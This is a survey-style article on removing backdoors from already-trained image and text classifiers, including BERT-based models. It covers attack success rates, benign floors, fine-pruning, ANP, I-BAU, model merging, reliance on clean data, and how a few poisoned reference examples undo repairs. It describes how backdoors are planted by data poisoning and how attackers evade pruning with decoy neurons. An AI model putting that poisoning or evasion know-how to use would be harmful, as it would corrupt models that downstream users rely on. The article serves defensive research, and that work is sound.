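# Removing backdoors from trained models without retraining: effectiveness and the need for clean or proxy data

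## Backdoors in trained models and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase, sentence structure or image pattern that an attacker chose. On every other input, the model works as its user expects. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but someone with access to the model can also edit its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) directly. Many people download finished models from sites such as Hugging Face instead of training their own, so the person who suspects a backdoor often had no part in the training. That person usually cannot retrain the model on clean data to remove the backdoor, so researchers have looked for ways to remove it from the finished model.

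### How a backdoor gets in, and why testing misses it

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, planted a backdoor in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They made poisoned versions of 100 negative reviews from a training set of 10,000 by inserting an irrelevant sentence (a longer variant of "I watched this 3D movie") at a random place in each and changing the label to positive. A network learns to use whatever predicts the labels, and in those 100 reviews only the inserted sentence predicted "positive". The trained network classified 95.47% of negative reviews containing the sentence as positive. Its accuracy on unmodified reviews was 84.37%, compared with 84.50% for the same network trained without the poisoned reviews.

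In the best-known image example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on pictures in which some stop signs carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. When they put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

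A careful user would normally hold back some labelled examples and accept the model if its accuracy on them is high enough. Both of these models would pass, because the held-out examples contain no trigger and the attacker left their behaviour on such examples intact. To test for the trigger, the user would have to guess it. Retraining the model for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their American sign detector on clean Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A model without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

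In the same experiments, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the American detector that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. This finding is more encouraging for defenders, because if a backdoor occupies identifiable parts of a network, they might be able to delete or overwrite those parts and leave the rest alone.

### Measuring an attack and its removal

Researchers report two numbers in almost every experiment. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Researchers usually compute it only on inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target, because otherwise a correct answer would count as a successful attack. Clean accuracy (CACC or ACC) is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger.

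A perfect defence may leave the ASR above zero, because the trigger changes the input and sometimes makes it harder to classify. In *BadNets*, the traffic-sign detector with no backdoor got 90.0% of ordinary signs right but only 82.0% of signs with the yellow square. The ASR measured on a model with no backdoor is called the benign floor, and a defence that reaches it has removed everything the ASR can detect.

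Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 positive sentences from film reviews and rewrites each into an odd sentence structure that serves as the trigger. The attacker wants the answer "negative". Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Deadwood Out*, measured such an attack on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences, and at their rates the backdoored model would classify 965 of the 1,000 as negative. A model that never had a backdoor would classify 165 as negative, presumably because some rewrites lose the original meaning and because classifiers make mistakes anyway. Now let a defence bring the count down to 150, an ASR of 15%. Read alone, the figure suggests a backdoor that still fires on about one input in seven. In fact the repaired model does no worse than the one that was never poisoned: the excess over the floor has gone from 800 sentences to none. (That the count is 15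 below the floor means little, since chance alone typically moves such a count by about 12.)

The same 15% would be a bad result if the trigger were a fixed extra sentence. The floor for that trigger in the same experiments is 2.2%, or 22 sentences in 1,000, so the backdoor would account for most of the 150.

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) also tests a never-poisoned model on every attack and treats its ASR as an approximate lower bound for any defence. The table lists the lower bounds from both papers on SST-2, along with the six attacks that recur in this literature.

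| Attack | What the trigger is | Floor in Arora and colleagues | Floor in Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Rare words such as "cf" or "mn"; in images, a small patch | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Learnable word substitution (LWS) | A learned combination of synonyms in place of the original words | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| HiddenKiller, or "Syntactic" | An uncommon sentence structure | 16.8% | 16.5% |
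| BITE | Words that already lean towards the target label | 41.4% | – |
| WaNet | A slight warp of the whole image | – | – |

The two attacks without an inserted word or sentence are hard to spot by eye. *Turn the Combination Lock* (Qi, Yao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of LWS in which "Almost gags on its own gore" becomes "Practically gags around its own gore". *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), the source of the HiddenKiller attack, gives an example in which a remark that there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". These attacks are several years old but remain standard tests. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), for example, uses BadNet and HiddenKiller.

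BITE has by far the highest floor, as expected, since its trigger is made of words that also push a clean model toward the target label. The floor depends just as much on the data. Arora and colleagues measured a floor for HiddenKiller of 58.3% on OLID, a collection of posts labelled as offensive or not, and 4.0% on the news articles of AG News. An ASR of 50% could therefore be a complete success for a defense in one experiment and a failure in another, so a floor is useful only if it comes from the same attack, data and kind of model.

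A low ASR can also come from a ruined model. In the SST-2 experiments of Tong and colleagues, the defence PURE cut the ASR to zero on all four attacks but also cut clean accuracy to 50.9%, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer on this two-class task. Clean accuracy therefore has to be reported with the ASR, and it needs its own control. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran eight defences on backdoored image classifiers and on twins trained the same way but without a working backdoor. Seven of the eight also lowered the twins' accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. Part of a published accuracy loss is therefore damage that the defence would do to any model, backdoored or not.

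### What the defender has

After training, the defender can read and change every weight in the model but does not have the training data, which stayed with whoever made the model. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, assume a defender who has downloaded models that may carry backdoors and who knows neither the triggers nor the poisoned examples. Even a defender who obtained clean training data might not be able to afford to retrain a large model. Nearly 60% of the 183 published defences that Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed in *SoK* work after training.

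A company that trained its own model on internet data and learns of the backdoor only after release is somewhat better off, because it still has the training set. However, it cannot tell which examples are poisoned. Tong and colleagues have this case in mind.

To make up for what is missing, each method assumes that the defender has something else to work with:

- Clean data, meaning examples that the defender believes to be free of poison. Li and colleagues use 20 to 50 examples per class. The amount can matter a good deal: fine-pruning, a defence that deletes neurons and then trains on clean data, cost a never-poisoned image classifier 3.79 points of accuracy in the tests of Xu and colleagues when it had 1% of the clean data, and 0.28 points when it had all of it.
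- Suspect data, which may contain poison. This can be the original training set or a small piece of it; Tong and colleagues allow for a defender who has only about 1%.
- Proxy models, trusted or not, to combine with the suspect model. For common tasks there are plenty. Tong and colleagues counted 262 versions of BERT-base, a small and popular language model, on Hugging Face that people had trained on SST-2 alone.
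- Knowledge of the trigger. A defender may know the exact phrase, or only that the trigger is some inserted word, or only what the backdoored model does when it fires.
- Compute, anywhere from a few minutes of arithmetic on stored weights to a full training run.

Knowledge of the trigger also matters because computing an ASR requires triggered inputs. Unlike the researcher who planted the backdoor, someone who downloaded the model cannot make these inputs, and so cannot check directly whether a repair has worked.

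### Merging models

Model merging combines the weights of several models into one model, and the simplest way to do it is to average them. Let $W_p$ stand for the weights of the suspect model and $W_1$ to $W_{n-1}$ for those of the proxy models. Arora and colleagues compute

$$W' = \frac{1}{n}\left(W_p + W_1 + \dots + W_{n-1}\right)$$

separately for each position in the network. No training takes place.

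A small rewriting shows why this could weaken a backdoor. Developers rarely train a model for one task from nothing. They start from a general pre-trained model with weights $W_0$ and fine-tune it, that is, train it a little further on examples of the task. The difference that fine-tuning makes, $\tau = W - W_0$, is the model's task vector. If all $n$ models started from the same $W_0$, then

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{1}{n}\left(\tau_p + \tau_1 + \dots + \tau_{n-1}\right).$$

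Averaging keeps the changes that the task vectors share at roughly full strength, and these should include the skill for the task. A change that only the suspect model carries shrinks to $1/n$ of its size. The ASR does not have to fall in the same proportion, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights, but Arora and colleagues report an average reduction of about 75%. If the proxy models share a backdoor with the suspect model, averaging preserves it just as it preserves a shared skill.

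All of this requires homologous models (some papers write "homogeneous"), which have the same architecture and were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. If the architectures differ, the positions do not line up. Even two networks with the same architecture can have their neurons in a different order. For example, the first neuron might respond to praise and the second to complaint in one network, and the reverse in the other. Both networks work equally well, but averaging them position by position produces neurons that respond half to praise and half to complaint, which is useless. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights mostly avoid this problem, since fine-tuning tends to make small changes and leave the neurons in their old roles. Arora and colleagues also require the models to do the same kind of task as the suspect model, so a sentiment classifier must be combined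 with other sentiment classifiers.

### Retraining-free is not data-free

A method is retraining-free if it changes the weights without training the deployed model again. It is data-free if it uses no real examples at any step, including tuning its settings and picking the final model. Papers often confuse the two, which is easy to do with merging because plain averaging of a fixed set of models is both. Tong and colleagues copy parts of a proxy model into the suspect model without training, but they choose the parts by testing candidates on suspect data. Li and colleagues also recombine parts of existing models without training, then use their small clean set to pick the best combination.

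Tuning is the step where a defence's reliance on data is easiest to overlook. ANP, a defence that deletes suspicious neurons, needs a threshold for which ones to delete. The benchmark that Xu and colleagues audited sets that threshold using the attack success rate on the test set, which no real defender knows. When they replaced it with a rule that doesn't use attack success, ANP lowered the accuracy of a never-poisoned model by 6.44 points instead of 2.49.

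Authors use "purification" in different ways, so readers cannot infer from the word alone what a method needs. Tong and colleagues list merging among the common ways to purify a model. Li and colleagues contrast "traditional model purification", which they say demands proxy data and retraining, with newer methods that combine models, yet they also write that their own defender "aims to purify" the models. Hu, Ding and colleagues write in *DUP* that purification typically requires full retraining or additional clean models. *PBP* (2024), a paper on malware classifiers, defines purification in a setting where the defender has a small clean dataset for fine-tuning. *SemPurify* (2026) uses the word for removing triggers from data, without changing any model.

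## Removal with a trusted clean dataset

The oldest way to remove a backdoor from a finished model uses a small set of clean, labelled examples. The assumption that these are available began with *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which considers a customer who sends training data to an outside company and gets a trained network back. This customer already has clean examples, held aside to check the network's accuracy. A person who downloads a model from Hugging Face may have none, but most later methods still make the same assumption.

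### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning relies on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons are active only when the trigger is present. The defender runs the clean set through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that detect visual patterns). The defender then deletes these neurons one by one, starting with those with the lowest average output, and stops once accuracy on the clean set has dropped by a set amount (4% in Liu and colleagues' tests). Finally, the defender fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data, which recovers most of the lost accuracy.

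Deletion alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% on a spoken-digit recogniser, and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector. The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were deleted, so these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

An attacker who expects pruning can get around it. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, deleted its least active neurons, trained the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restored the deleted neurons as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first, while the backdoor is in neurons that the task also needs. On the digit recogniser, pruning until the ASR fell to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% when the attacker had not planned for pruning.

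Fine-tuning weakens this attack, because clean examples activate the shared neurons and training therefore changes them. Without pruning, though, it still left an ASR of 52.0% on the digit recogniser and 41.9% on the sign detector. It is no more dependable against an ordinary backdoor. Training only updates neurons that are active on at least one example, and ordinary backdoor neurons are silent on clean ones. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor from the face recogniser, but it left an ASR of 43.5% on the digit recogniser and 92.1% on the sign detector. Pruning and fine-tuning together brought those two figures down to 2.0% and 28.8%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. (The attack on the sign detector counts any wrong answer as a success, so part of the 28.8% is probably ordinary error.)

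The defender needs data to identify the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, decide when to stop deleting them, and repair the damage through fine-tuning. Ranking the neurons requires only inputs, but the other two steps also require labels. Some methods rank neurons from the weights alone, but the defender still needs data for the repair. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* that skipping fine-tuning after a related kind of pruning tends to lower clean accuracy by more than 10%.

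Fine-tuning a model after pruning can also restore the backdoor. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) pruned a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs until the ASR of a BadNets attack was 0.3%. After they fine-tuned it on clean images, the ASR rose to 98.8%. Presumably the pruning had disabled the backdoor without fully removing it. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same fine-tuning lowered the average ASR from 16.8% to 0.2%, so a defender cannot know in advance whether fine-tuning will weaken the backdoor or restore it.

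### Adversarial neuron pruning

Low activity is a rough guide to which neurons carry a backdoor. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) used a more direct test, changing each neuron's weights and bias by up to a fixed percentage in the way that most reduced accuracy on clean images. After these changes, backdoored models misclassified more images than a clean model did, mostly as the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger. They attribute this to the changes activating backdoor neurons that are normally inactive.

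Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) turns this into a search for the neurons to delete. Each neuron gets a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and the method solves

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $L$ is the error on the clean set, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the harmful changes, limited in size by $\epsilon$. The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second lowers the mask of any neuron where these changes raise the error. The search alternates between one step that makes the changes more harmful and one that adjusts the masks. The defender then deletes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the others as they were, with no fine-tuning.

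Both terms are errors on clean examples, so ANP needs clean data to optimise them. It needs little because it learns values for neurons, which are far fewer than weights. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. Wu and Wang used 500 images, which is 1% of the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. ANP reduced the ASR to below 1% on five of six attacks and to 4.0% on the other, while clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points on average. Fine-pruning with the same 500 images left an ASR of 65.4% on Blend, an attack that mixes a faint second image into the whole picture.

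ANP did worse in later tests. Iwahana and colleagues tested it with five times as many clean CIFAR-10 images and with settings in the range Wu and Wang had found safe. It worked on three of six attacks, but the ASR stayed at 91% on Blend and at about 100% on two others. The two papers used different trigger images for Blend, which may explain some of the gap. Fine-pruning had an average ASR of 19.6% in the same comparison, though Iwahana and colleagues fixed its pruning ratio at 20%, far below the 68% to 82% that was needed in the original experiments.

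Wu and Wang suggest that a defender who faces an unknown attack can tune ANP's setting $\alpha$ on a known one, such as BadNets. To do that, the defender has to train a second model with a backdoor in it. Wu and Wang trained theirs on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and a defender with that much clean data could train a new classifier instead.

### I-BAU

ANP disturbs the neurons, whereas I-BAU disturbs the input. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, search for one small pattern $\delta$ that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image, and then train the model to give the right answers in spite of it:

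$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the clean images and their labels, $\theta$ represents the model's weights, and $C$ limits the size of the pattern $\delta$. The pattern resembles a trigger because the same $\delta$ is applied to every image, whereas ordinary adversarial training, which protects models against tampered inputs, gives each image its own perturbation. The defender does not need to know the attacker's target, since the search is for any pattern that produces wrong answers.

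The obvious procedure is to find the worst pattern, train against it, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times and found that the ASR fell slowly and erratically, with large differences between runs. The trouble is that the worst pattern changes as soon as the weights change, while the training step treats it as fixed. I-BAU adds a correction to that step. If $H$ is the average error above, its full gradient is

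$$\nabla_\theta H + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H.$$

The first part is the ordinary training signal, and the second accounts for how the pattern would shift as the weights change. Computing $d\delta/d\theta$ exactly is impractical for a large network, so I-BAU approximates it.

Both stages use the clean set, which supplies the images that the pattern is added to and the correct labels that the model is trained to predict. Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU still works with only 100 clean images, whereas the six other defences they tested all gave unacceptable results in that setting.

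### Fine-mixing

Defenders of language models often also have clean weights, the public pre-trained weights $W_0$ from which the suspect model started. Fine-mixing replaces a share of the suspect model's weights with the corresponding weights from $W_0$, then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. The replacement sets the corresponding entries of the task vector (the suspect weights minus $W_0$) to zero, which damages both the backdoor and the model's skill at the task. Fine-tuning then restores only the skill, because the clean examples contain no trigger.

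The mixing needs no data, provided that $W_0$ is free of backdoors. The repair does need data, and so does deciding how much to mix, since too little leaves the backdoor in place and too much means the model must relearn most of the task during fine-tuning. According to Tong and colleagues, earlier methods that edit individual weights also rely heavily on clean fine-tuning to restore the model, because their edits often fail to break the backdoor cleanly.

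### How much clean data is enough

Defenses usually assume access to clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Lin and colleagues attribute this assumption to most earlier work, including fine-pruning, ANP and I-BAU, although the main results for ANP used 1%. Iwahana and colleagues also use 5% because earlier papers did. The work of collecting this data varies widely, since 5% is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, about 3,400 sentences for SST-2, and more than 50,000 images for ImageNet-1K.

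Two papers from 2025 tested smaller clean datasets. The method of Iwahana and colleagues is related to I-BAU but works inside the network. It estimates how the trigger changes neuron activity, since the defender cannot measure these "trigger-activated changes" without the trigger. For each class, it computes the smallest single shift in the last hidden layer that would make the network assign every clean example to that class. Training on poisoned data tends to reduce the shift needed to reach the target class, so the method identifies the target by its unusually small shift. It then fine-tunes the model to classify clean examples correctly even with that shift added.

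The table shows its clean accuracy and ASR, averaged over six attacks on ResNet-18. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

| Share of training data used | CIFAR-10: accuracy / ASR | GTSRB: accuracy / ASR | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.7% / 99.7% | 94.2% / 99.0% | 62.2% / 99.8% |
| 1% | 90.6% / 1.0% | 70.2% / 0.0% | 56.7% / 0.0% |
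| 5% | 92.2% / 2.4% | 93.9% / 2.4% | 58.9% / 0.4% |
| 10% | 92.6% / 3.0% | 94.3% / 1.7% | 55.1% / 0.0% |

The 1% clean set was enough to remove the backdoor on all three datasets, but using this smaller set reduced accuracy, severely on GTSRB. The settings may explain that drop better than the dataset's complexity, which Iwahana and colleagues cite as the cause. Tiny-ImageNet has more than four times as many classes as GTSRB and lost only 5.4 points at 1%. The weight $\beta$, which sets how strongly the method favors removing the backdoor over preserving accuracy, was 2.0 for GTSRB and 0.1 for Tiny-ImageNet. Iwahana and colleagues chose 2.0 because the ASR on GTSRB sometimes stayed high at lower values. A real defender has no triggered inputs with which to measure ASR, so they couldn't have made that choice. The results therefore depend on triggered inputs as well as the clean data in the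 table.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) used as few as two clean images per class, or 20 for CIFAR-10. Its method, IMS, learns a mask and an inverse mask that switch off different parts of the network but leave a shared core on. The network under the inverse mask should fail on clean images but keep the backdoor. For each clean image, IMS looks for a perturbation that causes both this network and the complete one to misclassify the image, on the theory that such a perturbation must be using the backdoor. It then adjusts the first mask until the network under that mask classifies the perturbed images correctly.

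They compared IMS with nine other methods in 288 cases, combining eight attacks, four kinds of network, three datasets and three poisoning rates. The next table gives medians for five of the methods. The first figure in each cell is the share of the original clean accuracy lost to the defence, so a loss of 19% would take a model from 94% to about 76%. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that looks for weights that still perform well when changed slightly, and SAU trains against trigger-like perturbations, as I-BAU does.

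| Method | 2 images per class: accuracy loss / ASR | 10 per class: accuracy loss / ASR | 100 per class: accuracy loss / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 3.2% / 29.5% | 6.2% / 6.0% | 0.4% / 12.4% |
| ANP | 0.0% / 51.4% | 0.0% / 25.2% | 0.0% / 16.7% |
| IMS | 17.3% / 5.6% | 9.8% / 4.7% | 6.5% / 4.2% |
| FT-SAM | 19.0% / 4.6% | 3.6% / 4.8% | 0.0% / 3.3% |
| SAU | 23.5% / 1.9% | 11.6% / 2.0% | 4.5% / 2.3% |

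The results for the last three methods match those of Iwahana and colleagues. These methods have a low ASR that is nearly the same at all three dataset sizes, and almost all the benefit of extra images is in keeping the model accurate. By contrast, ANP does no measurable harm to accuracy at any size, but it needs more data to find the backdoor and still misses much of it at 100 images per class.

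A low ASR also makes repairs with small sets look better than they are, because it only counts answers that match the attacker's target. Suppose a model used to read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit and, after the repair, reads it as a warning sign. This lowers the ASR, but the car still doesn't stop. Dunnett and colleagues also measured how often the repaired model classifies triggered images correctly. At their median figures, a model that started at 94% accuracy would get only about 42% of triggered images right after FT-SAM with two images per class, and about 79% with 100 per class. IMS does better with two images per class, at about 57%.

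More clean data does not help when a method cannot find the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues also tried IMS on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, against an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. The median ASR was 67% with two clean images per class, 73% with ten, and 67% with a hundred.

### What a survey of 183 defences found

Most of these results come from small, easy datasets. Abad and colleagues examined how common this is across the field. They read the papers on backdoor defences from nine leading security and machine-learning conferences between 2018 and 2025, and added two influential defences published elsewhere, including fine-pruning. For each of the 183 papers, they recorded, among other things, whether the defender needs clean data, poisoned data, data beyond the training set, or extra models.

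They found that methods commonly require extra models and that many assume access to clean training data. They call the second assumption unrealistic for models shared through sites such as Hugging Face. But they accept a weaker assumption, which they call standard in the literature, that the defender has a clean holdout set of trusted examples the model never saw in training. Every threat model they describe includes this set, which the defender uses to measure clean accuracy and as a reference for spotting anomalies.

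Over 73% of the papers test on CIFAR-10 or the even easier MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. About 20% use ImageNet-1K. (The survey's conclusion gives 73% as the share that test *only* on the two easy datasets, but this is hard to reconcile with its finding that most papers use three datasets, so the weaker statement is safer.) Fewer than half of the papers report clean accuracy, about 48% at machine-learning conferences and 39% at security conferences. Some of those papers only detect backdoors and may need the figure less. For removal the omission is serious, because the main drawback of using a small clean set is lost accuracy.

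Abad and colleagues then ran 16 published defences in more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. Several defences did well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 I-BAU left an average ASR of about 25% and an accuracy of about 39%. Its accuracy was just as low on models with no backdoor, at 39.6%, while the defence that reduced accuracy least left 82.4%. NAD, which fine-tunes the suspect model guided by a second "teacher" model, kept accuracy in the sixties with an ASR between 20% and 33%.

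On ImageNet-1K, both I-BAU and NAD brought accuracy close to zero. I-BAU had one of the steadiest ASRs across the three datasets, but on the hardest one that was because the model no longer worked. Only Metasift combined an ASR near zero with a usable accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. It works on the training data before training, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded a trained model.

These experiments used every defence at its default settings, which Abad and colleagues say probably made some defences look worse than they are. This is a reasonable caveat for a collapse to zero, since any user with a clean set would notice the collapse and try to correct it. It is less convincing for a high ASR, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell that the settings are wrong.

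### Where a clean set would come from

In published experiments, the clean set is nearly ideal. Wu and Wang, for instance, trained the backdoored model on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set and drew the defender's images from the remaining 10%, so both sets came from the same source. Someone who downloads a model often cannot get such closely matched data, because the developer may have trained it on private data or may not say what the data was.

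The obvious substitute is data from a similar source, and Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers design for examples that come from the same distribution but were not in the training set. But even similar sources can differ a lot. Tong and colleagues found that a classifier trained on BBC news articles got 70.2% of the AG News articles right, compared with 95.4% for one trained on AG News itself. Briefly fine-tuning an AG News classifier on BBC articles should also lower its accuracy on AG News, though by less than training only on BBC articles would. The substitute data also has to be free of poisoned examples, which is hard to verify for anything collected from the internet.

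Labeling the clean data also takes time. At ten seconds each, the 3,400 sentences that make up 5% of SST-2 would take one person more than nine hours. The 50,000 images for ImageNet-1K would take about 140 hours, and the person would have to tell 1,000 classes apart. Medical scans or legal documents need an expert to label them.

Removing a backdoor does not require 5% clean data. Zeng and colleagues used 100 images and Iwahana and colleagues used 500. Labelling 500 images at ten seconds each takes less than an hour and a half, and a careful user needs some labelled examples in any case to check that the model works. Some methods may not need labels. Dunnett and colleagues assume that the defender has them, but every term in the IMS objective compares the network's outputs with and without its masks, and none uses true labels.

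This reply is convincing for a task with a few familiar classes, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. It is less convincing for tasks with more classes, which require more data. Ten images per class is 100 images for CIFAR-10, but 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet and 10,000 for ImageNet-1K. At that size, SAU and IMS still reduced the model's accuracy by about a tenth in the median case. FT-SAM reduced it by only 3.6%, which many users would accept, provided that their ten images per class look like the model's training data.

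## Removal when the reference data are contaminated

A defender who collects reference images from the internet or takes them from the training set may pick up some of the attacker's images. Papers on removal usually report results only for clean reference sets. In 2022, a group that included three of I-BAU's designers tested removal with contaminated sets.

### A few poisoned examples are enough

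*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences with a clean reference set and then with a slightly poisoned one. Two remove backdoors, and the other three do related jobs that also depend on trusted data. The first four rows of the table show results for the BadNets attack. In the last row, 20% of the training images had random wrong labels.

| Defence and its job | Reference set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
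|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: finds poisoned images | 100 images, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images caught (guessing: 50%) | 99.95% | 3.11% with 1 poisoned |
| MNTD: tells backdoored models from clean ones | 1,000 images, MNIST | AUC, a ranking score (guessing: 50%) | 99.92% | 62.78% with 10 poisoned |
| Neural Cleanse: removes a backdoor | 1,000 images, GTSRB | ASR (no defence: 97.4%) | 18.83% | 62.67% with 30 poisoned |
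| I-BAU: removes a backdoor | 1,000 images, GTSRB | ASR (no defence: 97.4%) | 12.58% | 81.82% with 8 poisoned |
| MW-Net: trains on wrongly labelled data | 100 images, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (no defence: 69.99%) | 91.18% | 81.84% with 20 mislabelled |

According to the paper's abstract, less than 1% poison is enough to ruin these defences, which is true of I-BAU but overstated for the others. The reference data contained exactly 1% poison for the two detectors, 3% for Neural Cleanse, and 20% for MW-Net, which still beat the undefended model by 12 points. Even so, 3% is a small error when choosing 1,000 images from a source that an attacker has tampered with.

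### Why so few images undo a repair

Neural Cleanse (2019) first tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for a small patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. A class that needs an unusually small patch is probably the attacker's target. Neural Cleanse then pastes that class's patch onto part of the reference set, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on the result. I-BAU also trains the model to give correct answers despite a trigger-like pattern.

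In the GTSRB test, the attacker's target was the "keep right" sign. A defence might train the model on a stop sign with the reconstructed patch and the label "stop". A poisoned image in the same reference set shows a stop sign with the attacker's real patch and the label "keep right", so training on it reinforces the association the defence is trying to remove. The poisoned image also contains the exact trigger, whereas the defence has only an approximation.

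Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive because it adds its pattern to fewer of the reference images than Neural Cleanse does, which leaves fewer corrective examples to outweigh the poisoned ones. (I-BAU's formula adds the pattern to every image, so they presumably mean the training procedure as people run it.)

The suspect model also relearns its old backdoor faster than a clean model would learn it. In one test from *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a clean model needed 15 passes through data with 1% poison to learn a BadNets backdoor, while repaired models needed three to six. In a harsher test, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) retrained repaired models for five passes on a set with less than 1% of the original poisoned examples. The ASR recovered quickly after every repair method but did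 not rise quickly in clean models. Eight images might therefore be enough to restore a backdoor even if they are too few to plant a new one.

This danger comes from training on the reference data. Tong and colleagues use suspect data only to choose which parts of another model to copy, and their method tolerates poisoned data much better.

Poisoned reference data could also mislead a defence that does not reconstruct the trigger. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repairs CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. The method searches for changes to an image that most disturb CLIP's internal representation of it, then trains CLIP to represent the changed image as it represents the original. With 20,000 images assumed to be clean, it reduced the ASR to below 1% for all six attacks tested, on two versions of CLIP. But if an original image already contained the trigger, its representation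 would probably be close to the attacker's chosen concept, and training would pull the representations of other versions of the image towards it.

### The odds of drawing a clean sample

The simplest way to get a reference set from suspect data is to pick examples at random and hope that they are clean. If a share $p$ of a large dataset is poisoned and the defender picks $n$ examples, the probability that none of them is poisoned is

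$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, the chance of a clean set is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The defender has a 63% chance of picking at least one poisoned example, which was enough to disable the frequency detector. With 1,000 examples, the chance of a clean set drops to about 1 in 23,000, and the chance of getting eight or more poisoned examples is about 78%. A defender who wants to be 95% sure of a clean set can pick at most five examples.

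Lower poisoning rates offer limited protection in large datasets, because people tend to draw larger samples from them. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which control of 0.01% of a web-scale dataset was enough for an attack. At that rate, a random sample of 20,000 examples, as many as GARD uses, would contain two poisoned examples on average and have only a 14% chance of containing none.

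### How well people and filters find clean images

Checking each example by hand should be safer than random selection, but how much safer depends on what the attacker changed. Some attacks change only the label, while others, such as BadNets, change both the image and the label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the image, for example by adding the trigger to pictures already in the target class, so every label remains correct.

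Zeng and colleagues prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each set. They hired 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each set to three of them. The experts missed 8.3% of the poisoned images when only the label was wrong and 10.8% when both the image and the label had changed. When only the image had changed, they missed more than 86%, hardly better than the roughly 90% expected from guessing.

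The experts also rejected 9.1% of the clean images. At these average rates, inspecting a set poisoned by changing both images and labels would leave about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones, or 1.3% poison, which is still more than the 0.8% that disabled I-BAU. For clean-label attacks, the remaining set would be about 9.5% poison, down from 10% before inspection. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people may do better with larger photographs, but Zeng and colleagues leave that question open.

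They also tried five automated filters, which give each image an outlier score and keep the 100 least unusual images in each class. The next table shows how many of the 100 images kept from the target class were clean.

| Attack | What it changes | Random choice | Worst filter | Best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
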